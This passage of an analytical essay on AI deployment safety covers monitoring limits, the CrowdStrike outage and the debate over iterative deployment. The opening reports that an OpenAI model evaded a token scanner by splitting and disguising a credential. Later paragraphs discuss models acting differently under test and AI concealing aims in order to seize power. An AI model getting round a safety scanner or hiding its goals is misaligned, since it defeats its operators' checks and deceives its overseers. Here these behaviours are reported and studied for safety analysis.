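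User approval is a poor measure, since many users liked GPT-4o's flattery. Automatic checks can also mislead. OpenAI reports that when a scanner blocked its long-running model from using an authentication token (a string that works like a password), the model split the token in two, disguised both parts and joined them only when its program ran, so the complete token never appeared in one piece before then. An operator relying on that scanner alone would have seen one blocked attempt followed by normal activity.

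Slow feedback also weakens the limit on harm. If a service makes 10 million decisions a day and staff can recognise a bad one after a day, k is about 10 million. If the harm takes 90 days to show, k is about 900 million, and the limit is 90 times as high.

An operator can reduce this problem by having people review a random sample of conversations, whether or not anyone complained. Two reviewers who work separately can also estimate how many failures both have missed. Suppose one finds 30 failures, the other finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second reviewer has found 40% of the first one's failures. If that rate holds for all failures, there are about 50 in the sample (20 / 0.4). The reviewers have found 38 of them, so both have missed about 12. This estimate will be too low if both tend to overlook the same kind of failure.

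Reviewers also have to understand what they are reading, and adding more reviewers wouldn't solve the problem if none of them could. Christiano warned that even without a sudden shock, things could get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand".

### A fault that stayed dormant for 142 days

Some faults have no noticeable effect until a rare condition occurs. The compiler bug behind Claude's 2025 workaround was one, and a fault in CrowdStrike's security software is an especially well-documented example.

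CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches business computers for attacks. The company regularly sends it small data files describing new attack patterns. On 28 February 2024, CrowdStrike released a version of the program that could handle a new type of pattern with 21 fields. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the program supplied only 20 values to compare with those fields. The missing value did no harm as long as a pattern accepted anything in the 21st field, because the program then never looked for it.

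All 12 automated test cases accepted anything in the 21st field. So did the patterns that CrowdStrike sent to customers in March and April, which worked normally. On 19 July the company sent a pattern that required a particular value in that field. The program tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike had also built a tool to check new patterns before release, but had built it on the assumption that the program would supply 21 values. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), it released the July file partly because it trusted this tool and because the earlier patterns had worked. But no number of successes like these would have been evidence about the 21st field.

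A staged rollout in February would also have missed the fault. One in July could have caught it, because the trigger arrived in a file whose release CrowdStrike controlled. A trigger outside CrowdStrike's control, such as a certain date, would have reached every machine at once.

In ordinary software, engineers can look for dormant faults directly. CrowdStrike, for example, has since added an automatic check that compares the number of fields with the number of values, and tests that require a particular value in each field. Engineers can't check refusal training this way because it has no list of fields to go through.

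### 78 minutes and 8.5 million machines

CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it 78 minutes later, much faster than any of the responses to AI failures described above. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices in that time, or about 109,000 a minute. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

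Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, used internet scans to look for disruptions at 2,232 US hospitals and found them at 759. Of the 1,098 services that went offline, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring fetuses. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days. The internet scans can't show whether any patients were harmed.

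Withdrawing the file protected only the machines that hadn't yet received it. A computer that crashes whenever it starts may not stay on long enough to download a correction, and Tully and colleagues write that each affected computer needed repair by hand. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes a less severe situation at ECU Health, a group of nine hospitals in North Carolina. ECU Health recorded 8,647 crashes, and restarting fixed most of the machines once the corrected file was available. Staff repaired the other 729 devices by hand, in many cases by starting Windows in a restricted mode and deleting the file. They received the first crash reports three minutes after CrowdStrike had withdrawn the update, and the hospitals' command centres operated for more than a day afterwards.

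The third premise, about correcting the system in time, is the one that failed. Most of the crashes were minor and all were obvious, but millions happened before CrowdStrike acted, and its correction couldn't reach many of the affected machines. The release could also be counted as a single catastrophic decision. Either way, the underlying problem was that CrowdStrike sent the file to everyone at once.

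The company already staged updates to the program itself, starting with its own staff and then early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither practice applied to the data files, which the company designed for responding quickly to new attacks.

If CrowdStrike had first sent the July file to 1% of the machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. To notice the crashes, it would have had to measure that group separately, because the total number of connected machines normally varies by about 1% from week to week. Responding faster to the full release would have helped much less. If machines crashed at a constant rate, withdrawing the file after 39 minutes would still have left more than four million affected.

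Testing on even one machine would very likely have revealed the fault, because the program crashed as soon as Windows sent it the relevant kind of event. CrowdStrike now tests every new pattern and releases it in stages, waiting after each one, so customers in the last stage get protection against new attacks later than before.

An AI company that runs its model on its own servers is in a better position than CrowdStrike, because a rollback reaches every user. But a failed safety fix is much harder to notice than a crash, and many businesses may depend on the same model. Suppose 1,000 companies use 1,000 different models, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious failure per year. About ten models will fail in a typical year, usually at different times, and the other companies can learn from the first failure. If all 1,000 companies use one model with the same 1% risk, the average is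 still ten failures a year, but all 1,000 companies fail together about once in 100 years. Letting some companies stay a version behind would limit the damage from faults in new updates, but not from a jailbreak that works on every version.

### Whether deployment teaches enough

Iterative deployment means releasing models in small steps and learning from each one. OpenAI writes that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks, to arrive in a single sudden moment. On that view, the only way to prepare was to treat existing systems as more dangerous than they seemed, and in 2019 the company initially withheld its model GPT-2. It now expects a series of gradually improving systems, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

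Limited use of the long-running model revealed failures that OpenAI's tests had missed, which is good evidence for part of this view. The company has a commercial interest in releasing models, but it doesn't claim that release is always the right way to learn. OpenAI says lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. It also says that if the risks become unacceptable, it may restrict a model to trusted users or release only the technologies the model helped to develop.

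The best-known critic is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares artificial superintelligence (ASI) to a space probe that nobody can reach after launch. In November 1982, NASA engineers radioed a software update to the Viking 1 lander on Mars to manage its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact. CrowdStrike's update similarly made some computers crash before they could download the repaired file, but people could fix those computers in person.

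Yudkowsky's other example from space is about the limits of testing. NASA lost the Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. A valve probably leaked fuel vapour during the 11-month flight and caused an explosion when the engine restarted. Engineers could test the probe in a vacuum chamber, but they couldn't reproduce 11 months without gravity. They understood the probe's physics far better than anyone understands a neural network.

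Yudkowsky argues that every AI experiment people survive involves a system that couldn't have killed them. A more capable system works under different conditions and, if it reasons well, will know that. He compares this to lending somebody ten dollars, which doesn't show whether you can trust that person with a billion. *AGI Ruin*, his earlier list of reasons for pessimism, allows that human science could solve the alignment problem with 100 years and unlimited retries, but he expects that people won't get those retries.

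Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, accepts that there may be a first critical try, which he ties to the first point at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. But he points out that people can learn from less severe failures, for instance by catching an AI that attempts to take over. People also sometimes get hard things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in situations that are similar enough but less dangerous. In an earlier reply to Yudkowsky, which a reader quotes in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano similarly expects developers to learn a lot about alignment from trial and error.

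Both sides agree that people can learn something from experience with weaker systems, but they disagree about whether it is enough. As another commenter points out, historical analogies can't settle this because they don't measure how much carries over from today's models to much more capable ones. Lawfare, reviewing a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also considers their central thesis unproven. It leaves open, among other questions, what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

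Another commenter suggests that the answer depends on how alignment fails. If a badly aligned model cheats on tasks or misunderstands its goals, people will probably survive and can correct it. If it deliberately hides its aims until it can seize power, its earlier good behaviour is weak evidence. Models already behave differently when they suspect a test, which is some sign of this difficulty. But researchers discovered this while the models were still weak enough to study, as supporters of iterative deployment would expect.

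For most of the failures in chatbots and coding assistants described here, the developers' approach seems right to me, because nobody could have listed those faults in advance and the operators could withdraw the faulty version. Yudkowsky's argument applies to systems that could do something irreversible before anyone stops them. For those, a monitor with a 30-minute delay cannot replace knowing what the system will do. A system can become one of these without a new release, for example when an operator gives it access to payments or a laboratory. The operator has to reconsider the worst case before making such a change, because monitoring can only reveal a mistake afterwards.
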